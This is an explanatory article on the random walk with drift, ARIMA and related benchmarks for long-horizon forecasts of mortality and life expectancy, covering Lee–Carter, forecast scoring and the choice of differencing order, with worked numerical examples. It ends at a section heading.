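# Random walk with drift, ARIMA and exponential smoothing as benchmarks for long-horizon mortality and life expectancy forecasts

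## What is being forecast, and how is a forecast judged?

Mortality forecasting is the branch of demography that estimates future death rates and, from them, how long people will live. Most forecasters extrapolate past trends and do not try to predict changes in medicine, smoking or incomes. The simplest tools for this are univariate methods, which forecast a series of yearly figures from its own past alone. Three of them, the random walk with drift, ARIMA models and exponential smoothing, serve as benchmarks, which means that a more elaborate method must have a smaller error than they do to be worth using. They differ mainly in how they continue the trend, so their forecasts can diverge over a longer horizon, which is the number of years between the last observation and the year forecast.

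### Death rates and life expectancy

A death rate is the number of deaths at a given age in a year, divided by the person-years the population lived at that age. Someone alive all year contributes one person-year, and someone who dies at the end of June contributes half. *Point and interval forecasts of mortality rates and life expectancy* (Shang, Booth and Hyndman, 2011), which compares ten forecasting methods, divides by the mid-year population instead, and this gives nearly the same rate.

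Forecasters usually work with the natural logarithm of the death rate. Shang and colleagues do so because high death rates also vary a great deal, and taking logs stabilizes that variation. Logs also help at long horizons, because a forecast on the log scale can never imply a negative death rate, and a steady percentage decline becomes a straight line, which is easy to extend. Suppose a death rate of 0.010, or ten deaths per 1,000 person-years, has been falling by 2% a year. A straight-line forecast of the rate itself subtracts 0.0002 every year and reaches zero after 50 years. A straight-line forecast of the logarithm lowers the rate by the same percentage every year, leaving it at about 0.0036 after 50 years.

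A life table turns one year's death rates into a life expectancy. The Office for National Statistics, the UK's statistical agency, begins with 100,000 imaginary births and takes them through these steps:

1. Convert each death rate m into q, the probability of dying before the next birthday, with q = 2m / (2 + m). A death rate of 0.020 gives a probability of 0.0198. The formula assumes that deaths fall evenly over the year of age, so infants need a separate calculation.
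2. Multiply the survivors at each age by q to get the deaths, subtract them, and carry the remaining survivors to the next age.
3. Count the years lived at each age: one for every person who survives it, and on average half for every person who dies.
4. Add up all the years lived from a given age onwards and divide by the number who reached that age.

So few people survive to the oldest ages that observed death rates there fluctuate widely. The Human Mortality Database, the usual source of data in this field, therefore replaces observed rates with a smooth curve from some age between 80 and 95 upwards (methods protocol, 2021). The curve starts at a younger age in small populations. Any published life expectancy is thus partly the output of a model.

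Period life expectancy is the average number of years a person would have left if one year's death rates applied for the rest of their life. In reality, death rates change over time. Cohort life expectancy accounts for this by following people born in one year through the death rates of each later year, so it requires a forecast if any of them are still alive. Office for National Statistics figures for the UK in 2024 put period life expectancy at birth at 83.3 years for females and 79.4 for males, and cohort life expectancy at birth at 90.2 years for females and 86.9 for males. The gap of roughly seven years comes entirely from projected improvements in mortality. In the forecasting literature, "life expectancy" without a qualifier normally means period life expectancy at birth.

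### Who uses the forecasts

Pension systems rely heavily on these forecasts. The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) projects US death rates through 2100 to estimate the public pension programme's income and spending over 75 years. Its central assumption is that the death rate, adjusted for age and sex, falls by an average of 0.73% a year. The low-cost scenario assumes 0.25% and the high-cost scenario 1.28%; a faster decline raises costs because people who live longer draw benefits for longer. Munnell (2026), in *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, calls the Trustees' current mortality assumption unpersuasive and argues that it helps to mask the effect of lower fertility and immigration on the programme's finances.

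Other countries link the retirement age to life expectancy. The Portugal News (2025), reporting on an OECD pension study, names eight that do so, including Denmark, Italy and the Netherlands. Life insurers and planners of health and aged care also need forecasts, though often for a particular age. As Shang (2012) points out in *Point and interval forecasts of age-specific life expectancies*, a pension provider with a 60-year-old client wants to know the years remaining at 60. Life expectancy at birth is of limited use for that.

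Over long horizons, small differences in the assumed trend produce large differences in the forecast. The Office for National Statistics publishes projections 50 years ahead, to 2074. Its main projection assumes that death rates at most ages will eventually fall by 1.1% a year, while the high and low life expectancy variants assume 1.9% and 0.5%. For girls born in 2049, cohort life expectancy is 96.9 years in the high variant and 88.3 in the low variant, a gap of 8.6 years.

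### Three places to apply a univariate method

A univariate method needs a single series, while mortality data form a grid of ages by years. Forecasters have three ways round this.

One approach is to forecast the life expectancy series itself. Each past year's life table supplies one number, and the method extends the series into future years. Shang did this at every age, treating each age as its own series. The approach is quick, but a forecast of life expectancy at birth contains no death rates, so an insurer cannot use it to estimate how many 85-year-olds will die in 2050.

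Forecasters can instead extend the log death rate at each age separately, making around 100 forecasts for each sex, and then use a life table to convert the results into life expectancy. Because each age keeps its own trend, death rates at neighbouring ages may drift apart over several decades, and nothing in the method prevents an absurd forecast in which 60-year-olds die at a higher rate than 65-year-olds.

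The remaining option is to fit a model of all ages that boils the grid down to one yearly index, and to apply the univariate method to the index. The standard model of this kind is the Lee–Carter method, which Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published in 1992:

log m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x)k(t) + error

Here m(x,t) is the death rate at age x in year t. The term a(x) is the average log death rate at age x over the fitting period, which is the span of past years used to estimate the model. Together, the a(x) values show how mortality varies with age. The index k(t) measures the general level of mortality in year t, and b(x) measures how strongly the log death rate at age x responds when k(t) changes. The error is the part of the log death rate at age x in year t that the other terms don't explain.

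Doubling every k(t) and halving every b(x) would leave the equation unchanged, so Lee and Carter fixed the scale by making the b(x) add up to 1 and the k(t) add up to 0. With 100 single years of age, the average b(x) is 0.01. If k(t) falls by 2 in a year, the death rate falls by about 2% at an age with b(x) = 0.01 and by about 4% at an age with b(x) = 0.02.

To estimate the model, Lee and Carter used principal component analysis, which finds the single pattern of change across ages that accounts for the most variation. They then adjusted each year's k(t) so that the model reproduced the total number of deaths. To forecast, they held a(x) and b(x) fixed and extended k(t) with a random walk with drift, k(t) = k(t−1) + d + error, where d is the average yearly change. An ARIMA model or exponential smoothing can be used to forecast k(t) instead.

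The forecast depends on whether a method is applied to life expectancy or to death rates. Assuming a constant yearly gain in life expectancy is different from assuming a constant percentage fall in death rates, because once hardly any children die, a further 2% fall in childhood death rates adds almost nothing to life expectancy. A good score for the random walk with drift on life expectancy is therefore weak evidence that it forecasts death rates well.

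### The data

Much of the published evidence comes from the Human Mortality Database, a joint project of the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research in Germany, the University of California, Berkeley, and the French national institute for demographic studies. It holds death counts, population estimates, death rates and life tables for 41 countries or areas. Its staff apply the same procedures to every country, which removes one source of spurious differences between them.

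The Human Mortality Database includes only populations with virtually complete death registration and census data, so most are relatively wealthy and industrialised. A benchmark that does well on this database has therefore been tested only on countries like these. The database's staff correct gross errors but not misreported ages, and they advise caution about mortality at the oldest ages. The series vary widely in length. Sweden's begins in 1751, that of the United States in 1933 and South Korea's in 2003, while Russia's ends in 2014.

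The figures also change after publication. For example, the Human Mortality Database's *What's New?* page lists a 2020 revision that added late-registered Japanese births and deaths for years back to 2001. A researcher who tests a method "as of 2005" on data downloaded today is using slightly better data than a forecaster had in 2005. The advantage is probably small for national totals.

### Scoring a forecast

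Waiting 30 years to judge a forecast is impractical, so researchers test forecasting methods on past data. In a rolling-origin evaluation, they withhold the later years, fit the method to the earlier ones, and compare its forecasts with what happened. Then they move the forecast's starting year forward and repeat. Shang withheld the last 20 years of data, ending in 2007, for 14 countries and both sexes, and scored forecasts one year and ten years ahead. This gave 20 one-year forecasts for each population but only 11 ten-year forecasts, running from 1987–1997 to 1997–2007. Neighbouring ten-year forecasts share nine of their ten years, so the 11 errors carry much less information than 11 independent errors.

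Judging a forecasting method from a single origin can be misleading. *Multi-dimensional Mortality (MDMx)* (2026) reports life expectancy forecasts up to 15 years ahead from six origins between 1960 and 2010. The average signed error was 1.88 years for the 1980 origin and −0.96 years for the 2000 origin, but 0.35 years over all six because errors in opposite directions cancelled.

Four measures cover most of what the studies report, and an invented example shows how they work. A forecaster predicts a country's life expectancy ten years ahead on five occasions, each time with an 80% prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome four times in five.

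| Forecast made in | Year forecast | Forecast | 80% interval | Actual | Actual minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 2000 | 77.0 | 76.0–78.0 | 77.4 | +0.4 |
| 1995 | 2005 | 78.2 | 77.2–79.2 | 78.9 | +0.7 |
| 2000 | 2010 | 79.6 | 78.6–80.6 | 80.9 | +1.3 |
| 2005 | 2015 | 81.3 | 80.3–82.3 | 81.7 | +0.4 |
| 2010 | 2020 | 83.0 | 82.0–84.0 | 82.4 | −0.6 |

The mean absolute forecast error (MAFE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their sign, here (0.4 + 0.7 + 1.3 + 0.4 + 0.6) / 5 = 0.68 years. Bias is the average of actual minus forecast, keeping the signs, here 2.2 / 5 = +0.44 years. A positive bias means that the life expectancy forecasts were too low on average. Some studies use forecast minus actual instead, so the sign convention needs checking in every study.

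Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the interval. Four of the five do, so coverage is 80%, which equals the intended level. That level varies between studies. Shang used 80%, while *Constructing prediction intervals for the age distribution of deaths* (2025) reports results for both 80% and 95%. Coverage is informative only when compared with the intended level, and it is easy to raise by making the intervals too wide to be useful.

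The interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery proposed in 2007, closes that loophole. It is the width of the interval plus, if the outcome falls outside, a penalty of 2/α times the distance by which it missed. Lower scores are better. Here α is the share of outcomes that the forecaster allows to fall outside, so for an 80% interval α is 0.2 and the multiplier is 10. In the example every interval is 2.0 years wide, and only the 2010 outcome missed, by 0.3 years, so that forecast scores 2.0 + 10 × 0.3 = 5.0. The average over all five is 2.6. If the forecaster had halved the intervals to 1.0 year, three outcomes would have missed and the average would have risen to 3.2. Doubling them to 4.0 years would have covered every outcome but raised the average to 4.0.

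Scores from different studies can rarely be compared directly. Shang averages the MAFE over all ages as well as all years, and the result tends to be smaller than a MAFE for life expectancy at birth because people at 95 have only a few years left to live, which keeps the errors at that age small. For log death rates, an error of 0.1 means the rate is off by roughly 10%, and a plain average gives age 10, when almost nobody dies, as much weight as age 80. The most accurate method for log death rates can therefore differ from the most accurate method for life expectancy.

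It also matters whether the researcher had seen the test years when choosing the method. Shang used an earlier 20-year period to choose how to combine methods and kept the final 20 years for testing. *Generalized survival energy models with exogenous covariates for mortality prediction* (2026) describes its results as a development-stage evaluation rather than a final test on untouched data, a distinction that many papers leave unstated.

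### How long is a long horizon?

In published tests, "long horizon" mostly means 10 to 30 years. That same 2026 paper forecast only five years ahead, from four origins. Shang's longest horizon was ten years and MDMx's was 15. *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* (2026) presents forecasts 30 years ahead, which is near the upper end of the range in the literature. Users want forecasts 50 or more years ahead. The US Trustees need 75 years, and in June 2026 the Office for National Statistics' *Period and cohort mortality rates (qx) and expectations of life (ex)* (2026) extended the UK projections to 2124 at a user's request.

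Longer tests are scarce partly because few countries have enough data. A 50-year test with a 30-year fitting period needs 80 years of death rates, and only sixteen countries in the Human Mortality Database have a national series that starts early enough. Even in those countries, the data end around 2024, so a 50-year test forecast can start no later than about 1974.

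## How does a random walk with drift forecast mortality?

A random walk with drift starts at the last observed value and adds the same amount every year. That amount, the drift, is the average yearly change over the fitting period. The underlying model describes how a series moves from one year to the next:

y(t+1) = y(t) + c + e(t+1)

Here y(t) is the value in year t, which may be a life expectancy, a log death rate or the Lee–Carter index. The drift is c, and e(t+1) is a random error that averages zero. Shang used this equation for life expectancy. Because the future errors average zero, they drop out of the point forecast, which for h years after the last observation y(n) is:

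forecast of y(n+h) = y(n) + ch

### Estimating the drift

Forecasters estimate c by averaging the yearly changes. When they add the changes up, every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels:

c = [(y(2) − y(1)) + (y(3) − y(2)) + … + (y(n) − y(n−1))] / (n − 1) = (y(n) − y(1)) / (n − 1)

The forecast is therefore the straight line through the first and last observations, extended into the future. Girosi and King (2007), in *Understanding the Lee-Carter Mortality Forecasting Method*, give the example of a forecast for 2030 from data for 1950 to 2000. The forecast is the value for 2000 plus 30 times one-fiftieth of the change since 1950, so the 49 values in between have no effect on it.

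An invented series of life expectancies shows the arithmetic:

| Year | Life expectancy | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 78.0 | – |
| 2006 | 78.5 | +0.5 |
| 2007 | 78.6 | +0.1 |
| 2008 | 79.1 | +0.5 |
| 2009 | 79.2 | +0.1 |
| 2010 | 79.0 | −0.2 |

The five changes add up to 1.0, so the drift is 0.2 years of life expectancy per year. The shortcut gives the same answer, since (79.0 − 78.0) / 5 = 0.2. The forecast for 2030, which is 20 years ahead, is 79.0 + 20 × 0.2 = 83.0 years. If the figure for 2007 had been 77.6 instead of 78.6, the forecast would still be 83.0.

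If the model is correct, estimating the drift from only the first and last values loses no information, because all the information about the drift lies in the yearly changes, and their average depends only on those two values. Girosi and King give the variance of the estimated drift as the variance of the yearly errors divided by n − 1, so a forecaster needs four times as many years of data to halve the standard error. The middle values do help to estimate the size of the yearly errors, and hence the width of the prediction interval. However, an abnormal year at either end of the series changes the slope of the whole forecast.

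### Regression lines and random walks without drift

The obvious alternative is to fit a regression line, the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the observations from every year. *Introduction to Forecasting*, a set of online course notes, contrasts this line with the drift method's line through the first and last observations.

For the invented series, the regression line rises by 0.217 years per year, only slightly faster than the drift of 0.2, but it does not have to pass through the last observation. In 2010 the line is at 79.3, while actual life expectancy was 79.0. The regression forecast for 2011 is 79.5, a gain of half a year, which is more than twice the usual annual gain. A random walk with drift cannot produce this jump because its forecast always starts from the last observation.

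| Method | 2011 | 2020 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk without drift | 79.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
| Random walk with drift | 79.2 | 81.0 | 83.0 |
| Regression line | 79.5 | 81.4 | 83.6 |

The regression forecast also depends on the middle years. Lowering the 2007 figure by one year steepens the line and raises the forecast for 2030 from 83.6 to 84.1.

Which line is better depends on whether departures from the trend last. In a simple regression they are temporary, so a year below the line is no reason to expect later years to be below it. In a random walk with drift, the series continues from its latest value and has no fixed line to return to. *Stochastic and deterministic trends*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's forecasting textbook, calls the regression version a "deterministic trend" and the random walk version, in which errors accumulate, a "stochastic trend". The two can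 give similar point forecasts but imply very different uncertainty.

Dropping c from the equation gives a random walk without drift, which repeats the last observation at every horizon. Shang and Booth (2020), in *Synergy in fertility forecasting*, explain that for birth rates, the model without drift assumes a constant underlying rate, while the model with drift assumes a constant underlying change in the transformed rate. Fertility has risen as well as fallen, so a forecast of no change is a strong benchmark. In an earlier comparison that Shang and Booth cite, only four of 20 major methods for completing the fertility of a birth cohort were consistently more accurate than assuming no change.

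Mortality has had a much clearer direction. If life expectancy keeps growing by 0.2 years per year, a flat forecast is two years too low after ten years and four years too low after 20. A random walk without drift is therefore very easy for a mortality forecast to beat, and beating it shows little more than that the forecast includes the trend.

### What the model assumes

The first assumption is that shocks are permanent. Franses and Kleibergen (1996) show this by substituting the equation into itself repeatedly, which gives:

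y(t) = y(0) + ct + e(1) + e(2) + … + e(t)

A random walk with drift carries every past error forward in full. If a severe influenza season lowers life expectancy by half a year, the forecast starts half a year lower and would be lower at every horizon even if the drift estimate stayed the same. Carrying the change forward is reasonable when it lasts, as with a new treatment that doctors go on using, but wrong for an influenza season whose effect disappears by the following year.

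The model also assumes that yearly changes are independent, so an unusually large gain this year should not help predict the size of next year's gain. The influenza example also breaks this assumption, because a sharp fall tends to precede a rebound. Forecasters can check for independence by calculating the autocorrelation of the changes, which is the correlation between each change and an earlier one. *Simple forecasting models*, a set of Duke University course notes, gives a rule of thumb for large samples: an autocorrelation is statistically significant if it is further from zero than 2 divided by the square root of the number of observations. With 50 yearly changes the threshold is 0.28, so the test can easily miss moderate dependence in a mortality series of ordinary length.

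Finally, the model assumes that the drift stays the same throughout the fitting period and the forecast. Over several decades, this assumption matters more than the others because the forecast multiplies any error in the drift c by the horizon h. If the true drift is 0.15 years per year and the estimate is 0.20, the forecast is half a year too high after ten years and 2.5 years too high after 50.

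According to the Duke notes, the average step in a finite sample is generally a poor guide to the current drift, and a simulated random walk with no drift often appears to have a trend. The notes recommend using theory and outside information to decide whether to include a drift. In their example, the daily exchange rate between the dollar and the euro, the average change is only a tenth of its standard error and there is no reason to expect a long-run trend. The case for a drift is stronger for mortality, because death rates have fallen for generations and the causes, such as better medicine and living conditions, are known. This supports a nonzero drift but does not show that the drift is constant. Booth and Tickle (2008), in *Mortality Modelling and Forecasting*, consider extrapolation usually reasonable for mortality but list exceptions, including fluctuations in Russia and a period of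 stagnation in Australia in the 1960s.

### What constant drift means on each scale

Constant drift adds the same number of years to life expectancy every year or, when the model is applied to log death rates, lowers a death rate by the same percentage every year. Actuaries express this percentage fall as a constant reduction factor, the ratio of a future death rate to today's. Booth and Tickle note that extending the log death rate at each age in a straight line is equivalent to holding these factors constant.

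The two assumptions conflict because the same percentage fall in child mortality adds less to life expectancy as fewer children die. When 50 of every 1,000 babies die, a 2% fall saves one baby per 1,000. If each survivor lives another 70 years, life expectancy rises by 0.07 years. When only five of every 1,000 die, a 2% fall saves one baby per 10,000, and life expectancy rises by about 0.008 years, even if each survivor lives for 80 years.

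The effect of falling adult mortality on life expectancy does not fade in the same way. From middle age onwards, death rates rise by roughly 10% with each year of age, so a 1% fall at every adult age gives people the death rates of someone about a tenth of a year younger and adds very roughly 0.1 years to life expectancy. Once child mortality is very low, a steady gain of 0.2 years per year requires adult death rates to fall by about 2% a year. If part of the past gain came from falling child mortality, adult death rates must fall faster than before to keep life expectancy rising at the same pace. A random walk with drift on life expectancy implies this acceleration, whereas one on log death rates does not and usually forecasts slowing gains in life expectancy.

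Neither scale is correct by definition. Shang tested straight-line forecasts of life expectancy because earlier research had found that past gains were nearly linear, though demographers disagreed about whether the gains would continue. Booth and Tickle report that the historical record supports the linear method, but forecasters have rarely used it beyond the short term. In *The impact of the choice of life table statistics when forecasting mortality*, Bergeron Boucher, Kjærgaard and colleagues (2019) compared five extrapolative models, each built on a different life table measure, and found that the choice of measure significantly affected the forecasts.

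When each age's log death rate has its own drift, even a small difference in drift, perhaps due to chance, makes the death rates at neighbouring ages diverge. If the death rate falls by 2.0% a year at one age and 1.5% at the next, the ratio between the two rates changes by about 28% over 50 years. Even so, Booth and Tickle describe a 1997 study by William Bell in which forecasting each age with its own random walk with drift was at least as accurate as more complex methods, including Lee–Carter.

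When the Lee–Carter index k(t) follows a random walk with drift d, the forecast log death rate at age x changes by b(x)d every year, so each age still follows its own straight line. Girosi and King prove that the Lee–Carter method is a special case of a random walk with drift for all ages at once, with a restriction on how the yearly errors at different ages move together. Lee–Carter estimates are more precise if the restriction holds but can be biased if it doesn't, while the unrestricted random walk remains unbiased. Girosi and King therefore prefer Lee–Carter only where forecasters are highly confident in its assumptions. They also prove that under both approaches the age pattern eventually becomes less and less smooth.

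### Lee and Carter's forecast for the United States

Lee and Carter estimated their model from US death rates by age for 1933 to 1987, for both sexes combined. The index they then modelled reached back far enough to include the influenza epidemic of 1918. According to *The Lee-Carter Model* (2017), a Princeton course handout that reproduces much of their work, they found that the index behaved like a simple random walk with drift except in 1918:

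k(t) = k(t−1) − 0.365 + error

The exception was necessary because the epidemic was a temporary spike. In a random walk, the rise in 1918 would be permanent and the recovery in 1919 would be an unrelated random fall. These two large changes would also inflate the estimate of how much mortality normally varies from year to year. The standard remedy is a dummy variable, an extra term that absorbs the effect of one unusual event so that the other years determine the rest of the model.

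The b(x) values convert the drift of −0.365 into a yearly change in the death rate for each age group. Lee and Carter used 19 age groups, from infants to people aged 85 and over, so the average b(x) was about 0.053. In a group with that value, the death rate falls by about 1.9% a year. Death rates fall faster at younger ages, where b(x) is larger.

The yearly errors had a standard deviation of 0.652, nearly twice the size of the drift. If they are normally distributed, the index should rise in more than a quarter of all years, even though the long-run trend is downward. Over several decades, the drift outweighs the errors. The handout gives the index as −11.05 in 1989, and 61 years of drift bring it to −11.05 − 61 × 0.365 = −33.3 in 2050. The corresponding life expectancy is 84.3 years, close to Lee and Carter's result. For comparison, the handout quotes the Social Security Administration's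 forecast of 80.2 years for 2050.

In this application the forecast starts from the death rates that the fitted model gives for the last year, which can differ from the observed rates. The handout illustrates the effect with a forecast of 2013 from 1989. The forecast death rates were somewhat too low between about ages 20 and 50, because the actual age pattern in 1989 already differed from the fitted one. Starting from the actual 1989 rates, with the same drift and b(x), gave much better results.

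Lee and Carter chose the random walk with drift after testing several ARIMA models. Girosi and King report that Lee and Carter found it the most appropriate for the US data and made clear that other data might need a different model. Outside 1918, the yearly changes in the index looked independent, so a more complex model could have explained little more.

Most later researchers made the same choice. Booth and Tickle found that the random walk with drift suited almost all applications of the method, and Basellini, Camarda and Booth (2023), in *Thirty years on*, describe the index as "almost invariably linear". *Identifiability issues of age-period and age-period-cohort models of the Lee-Carter type* (2016) lists exceptions that used ARIMA(1,1,0) or ARIMA(0,1,1), which keep the drift but let each year's change depend on what happened the year before.

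## What does ARIMA add to a random walk with drift?

A random walk with drift assumes that yearly changes are independent and that their average stays the same. Autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models can relax either assumption. An ARIMA(p,d,q) model differences a series d times, then describes the result with p past values and q past errors. The past values and errors mainly affect the first few years of a forecast. Over several decades, the forecast depends mostly on d and on whether the model includes a constant.

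### Building the model

Differencing replaces each value with its change from the year before. Differencing a life expectancy series once gives the yearly gains, and differencing it twice gives the changes in those gains. If w(t) is the series after d differences, the model is:

w(t) = c + φ₁w(t−1) + … + φₚw(t−p) + e(t) + θ₁e(t−1) + … + θ_q e(t−q)

Here c is the constant and e(t) is the random error. The φ coefficients measure how much each value depends on earlier values (the autoregressive part), and the θ coefficients measure how much of each earlier error carries over (the moving-average part).

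With d = 1 and no φ or θ terms, the equation becomes y(t) − y(t−1) = c + e(t), which is the random walk with drift. Nau's *Slides on ARIMA models* lists it as ARIMA(0,1,0) with a constant. Removing the constant gives the random walk without drift.

The invented life expectancy series, which ends at 79.0 in 2010 and has a drift of 0.2 years per year, illustrates the effect of the extra terms. Its last change was −0.2, which is 0.4 below average. Suppose an ARIMA(1,1,0) model has the same average change and φ = −0.4, so that a poor year tends to precede a good one. The forecast change for 2011 is 0.2 + (−0.4) × (−0.4) = 0.36. The next two are 0.14 and 0.23, and from the fifth year onwards every change is within 0.005 of 0.2. The forecast for 2030 is 83.1 years, compared with 83.0 from the random walk with drift.

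The effect of a moving-average term on the yearly change fades even faster. In an ARIMA(0,1,1) model with θ = −0.4 and a last error of −0.4, the forecast again rises by 0.36 in 2011, then by exactly 0.2 a year, reaching 83.2 in 2030. In both models, the extra term shifts the forecast line up or down without changing its slope.

The same fading appears in a real series about as long as those mortality forecasters use. Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, fitted an ARIMA(2,1,2) model with drift to 55 yearly figures for US electricity generation. The average yearly increase was 66 billion kilowatt-hours. The forecast increases from 2005 onwards were 1, 127, 15, 107, 35, 89, 50, 77 and 59, alternating below and above that average and getting closer to it each year. The four coefficients that this model adds to a random walk with drift made the forecast complicated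 for the first few years, after which it was almost a straight line.

### What fixes the long-run path

*Constants and ARIMA models in R*, Hyndman's post on R-bloggers, describes where forecasts end up for each combination of d and the constant. The last column below shows the simplest model of each type applied to the invented series. The row with a fixed trend line is the regression forecast, from a d = 0 model with a line in place of the constant.

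| d | Constant | Long-run forecast | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | The average of the data | 78.7 |
| 0 | Replaced by a trend line | The fixed trend line | 83.6 |
| 1 | No | A level set by the last few observations | 79.0 |
| 1 | Yes | A line with the average past slope | 83.0 |
| 2 | No | A line with the latest slope | 75.0 |
| 2 | Yes | A curve that keeps getting steeper | about 38 |

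The last two rows extend the 0.2-year fall in 2010. With d = 2 and no constant, the fall repeats every year. Adding a constant makes the fall grow every year, because the yearly changes happened to shrink on average over the fitting period. Software therefore normally excludes a constant when d = 2. For example, the default settings in R Documentation's *Estimate an ARIMA model* limit d to 2 without a constant and 1 with one.

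Six observations exaggerate the contrast, and few forecasters would take the slope from a single year. Most models with d = 2 also have a moving-average term, which makes the slope a weighted average of past changes. In an ARIMA(0,2,1) model with θ = −0.8, the latest change has a weight of 20%, the one before it 16%, and each earlier change 80% of the weight of the change that followed it. The last ten changes together have 89% of the weight. Some forms of exponential smoothing weight past changes in the same way. The random walk with drift gives every change in the fitting period the same weight.

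So the order of differencing, d, determines how much of the past data goes into the slope. Choosing d = 1 with a constant assumes that the long-run average pace of change will resume immediately, while choosing d = 2 assumes that the recent pace will last.

### Automatic selection

Choosing p, d and q by eye takes skill, and a forecaster with 100 ages and two sexes has 200 series to model. Hyndman and Khandakar automated the choice in their forecast package for the programming language R. *8.7 ARIMA modelling in R*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook, describes the later default version. For yearly data it works as follows:

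1. Test whether the series is stationary, which roughly means that it varies around a constant level in a stable way. If the test rejects this, difference the series and test again. Stop at the first result that is not significant, or at d = 2. The number of differences taken is d.
2. Fit four models with that d: ARIMA(0,d,0), ARIMA(1,d,0), ARIMA(0,d,1) and ARIMA(2,d,2). Include a constant unless d = 2. If d is 0 or 1, also fit ARIMA(0,d,0) without a constant.
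3. Keep the model with the lowest corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc), a score that balances fit against the number of coefficients.
4. Try similar models by raising or lowering p, q or both by one, and by adding or removing the constant where d allows it. Move to any model with a lower AICc and repeat until none of the neighbours is better.

Step 1 uses the Kwiatkowski-Phillips-Schmidt-Shin (KPSS) test, one of several unit-root tests, which check whether shocks to a series are permanent. Most of the others assume that shocks are permanent unless there is strong evidence otherwise, which Hyndman and Khandakar say biases the result towards too many differences. They prefer the KPSS test, which assumes the opposite, because unnecessary differencing makes forecasts worse and prediction intervals wider, though they acknowledge that the econometrician David Hendry took a contrary view.

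Life expectancy and log death rates have strong trends, so they nearly always fail the first test, which makes d at least 1. The default procedure does not try a fixed trend line, even where one would fit well. For most mortality series, the choice is therefore between d = 1 and d = 2.

The procedure uses the AICc to choose the rest of the model. The ordinary Akaike criterion, which Hyndman and Khandakar used in 2008, is −2 log L + 2k, where L is the likelihood (how probable the model makes the observed data) and k is the number of estimated quantities. The correction in the OTexts textbook adds 2k(k+1)/(T−k−1), where T is the number of observations. A random walk with drift has k = 2, for the drift and the variance of the errors, and an ARIMA(2,1,2) model with a constant has k = 6. The larger model's penalty is 9.2 points higher with 69 yearly changes and 13.3 points higher with 21. A short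 series therefore favours the random walk with drift once the procedure has chosen d = 1.

The random walk with drift is also one of the starting models whenever d = 1, so the procedure chooses another model only if that model has a lower score. For mortality, automatic ARIMA often selects the random walk with drift, and its forecasts are then identical to the benchmark's.

The number of differences, d, is the choice that matters most at long horizons, and it depends on a significance test because the AICc cannot compare models with different values of d. A model with d = 1 describes yearly changes and a model with d = 2 describes changes in those changes, so their likelihoods are computed from different data. Hyndman and Khandakar considered a technical workaround but found that it tended to select too many differences.

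### Why d is uncertain

Mortality forecasters often have only 30 to 70 yearly values, too few to tell a lasting change of pace from a run of poor years. Suppose life expectancy rose by an average of 0.225 years per year for 40 years, then by 0.10 per year for the next ten, and is now 81.0. The average gain over the 50 years is 0.20 per year.

| Model | Yearly gain in the forecast | Forecast 30 years ahead |
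|---|---|---|
| ARIMA(0,1,0) with a constant | 0.20 | 87.0 |
| ARIMA(0,2,1) with θ = −0.8 | 0.11 | 84.4 |

Switching from d = 1 to d = 2 lowers the forecast by 2.6 years. The switch would have raised the forecast if the pace had increased in the last decade instead.

The data give little help in choosing between the two. If yearly changes vary around their average with a standard deviation of 0.25 years, the difference between a 40-year average and a ten-year average has a standard error of 0.088 years. The observed difference of 0.125 years is only 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The slower pace would have to last about 27 years before the difference reached two standard errors. By then, a forecaster who had kept d = 1 would have spent more than two decades making forecasts that were too high.

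With so little evidence, the result depends heavily on the test's starting assumption. In this example, the KPSS test will tend to leave d at 1, whereas a test that starts by assuming that shocks are permanent may well lead to d = 2. *Chapter 10 ARIMA models*, a set of notes on the textbook, warns that unit-root tests rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting answers. One more year of data, even an unremarkable one, can also push a borderline test over its threshold and change a long-range forecast by several years.

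The boundary between d = 1 and d = 2 is also less sharp than it looks. If φ in an ARIMA(1,1,0) model is close to 1, the effect of an unusual change fades so slowly that the forecast follows the recent slope for years. Changing φ from −0.4 to 0.8 would lower the 2030 forecast for the first invented series from 83.1 to 81.4. It is often impossible to tell from a short series whether φ is 0.8 or 1, and with φ = 1 the model in effect has d = 2.

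Prediction intervals normally leave out this uncertainty. *Forecasting*, a chapter of the standard Box–Jenkins textbook on ARIMA models, derives its forecasts as though the model were known exactly and adds that errors in the estimated coefficients matter little unless the series is short. But many mortality series are short, and an error in d matters more than a small error in a coefficient.

In a 2009 conference paper, *Coherent mortality forecasting via the aggregate measure of life expectancy*, Torri applied univariate ARIMA models to life expectancy and found that the forecasts varied greatly with the fitting period. She therefore tested the series for structural breaks, which are lasting changes in a trend, and suggested models in which the trend can change over time.

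### Forecasting the record

One response to unstable national trends is to forecast a steadier series. In *Forecasting life expectancy in an international context*, Torri and Vaupel (2012) used a univariate ARIMA model to forecast best-practice life expectancy, the highest national value in a given year. They chose this series because it had risen almost linearly over the past two centuries. A near-linear rise suits a model with d = 1 and a constant, and the choice of d matters less because the average past slope and the recent slope are similar. The series can keep rising even if the leading country slows, because another country can take over the record.

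Torri and Vaupel then forecast the gap between record life expectancy and that of a particular population, with Italy and the United States as examples. They compared two models of the gap. The first, geometric Brownian motion, is a random walk with drift for the logarithm of the gap, so the gap tends to grow or shrink by a constant percentage. The second is a mean-reverting process, in which the gap returns to a long-run level after a shock. The models therefore differ in whether shocks have a lasting effect on a country's position relative to the leader.

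Torri and Vaupel's forecasts for different countries are positively correlated because they all depend on the same forecast of record life expectancy. Separate ARIMA models for each country would miss this correlation, even though countries share medical advances and their life expectancies have tended to rise together.

The logarithm exists only for a positive gap, so no country can overtake the forecast record. Pascariu, Canudas-Romo and Vaupel, in *The double-gap life expectancy forecasting model*, point out this limitation and propose a related method that also uses the gap between the sexes. All the national forecasts also share any error in the slope of the record, so if the record starts rising more slowly, they will all be too high.

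### Two forecasts of US death rates by cause

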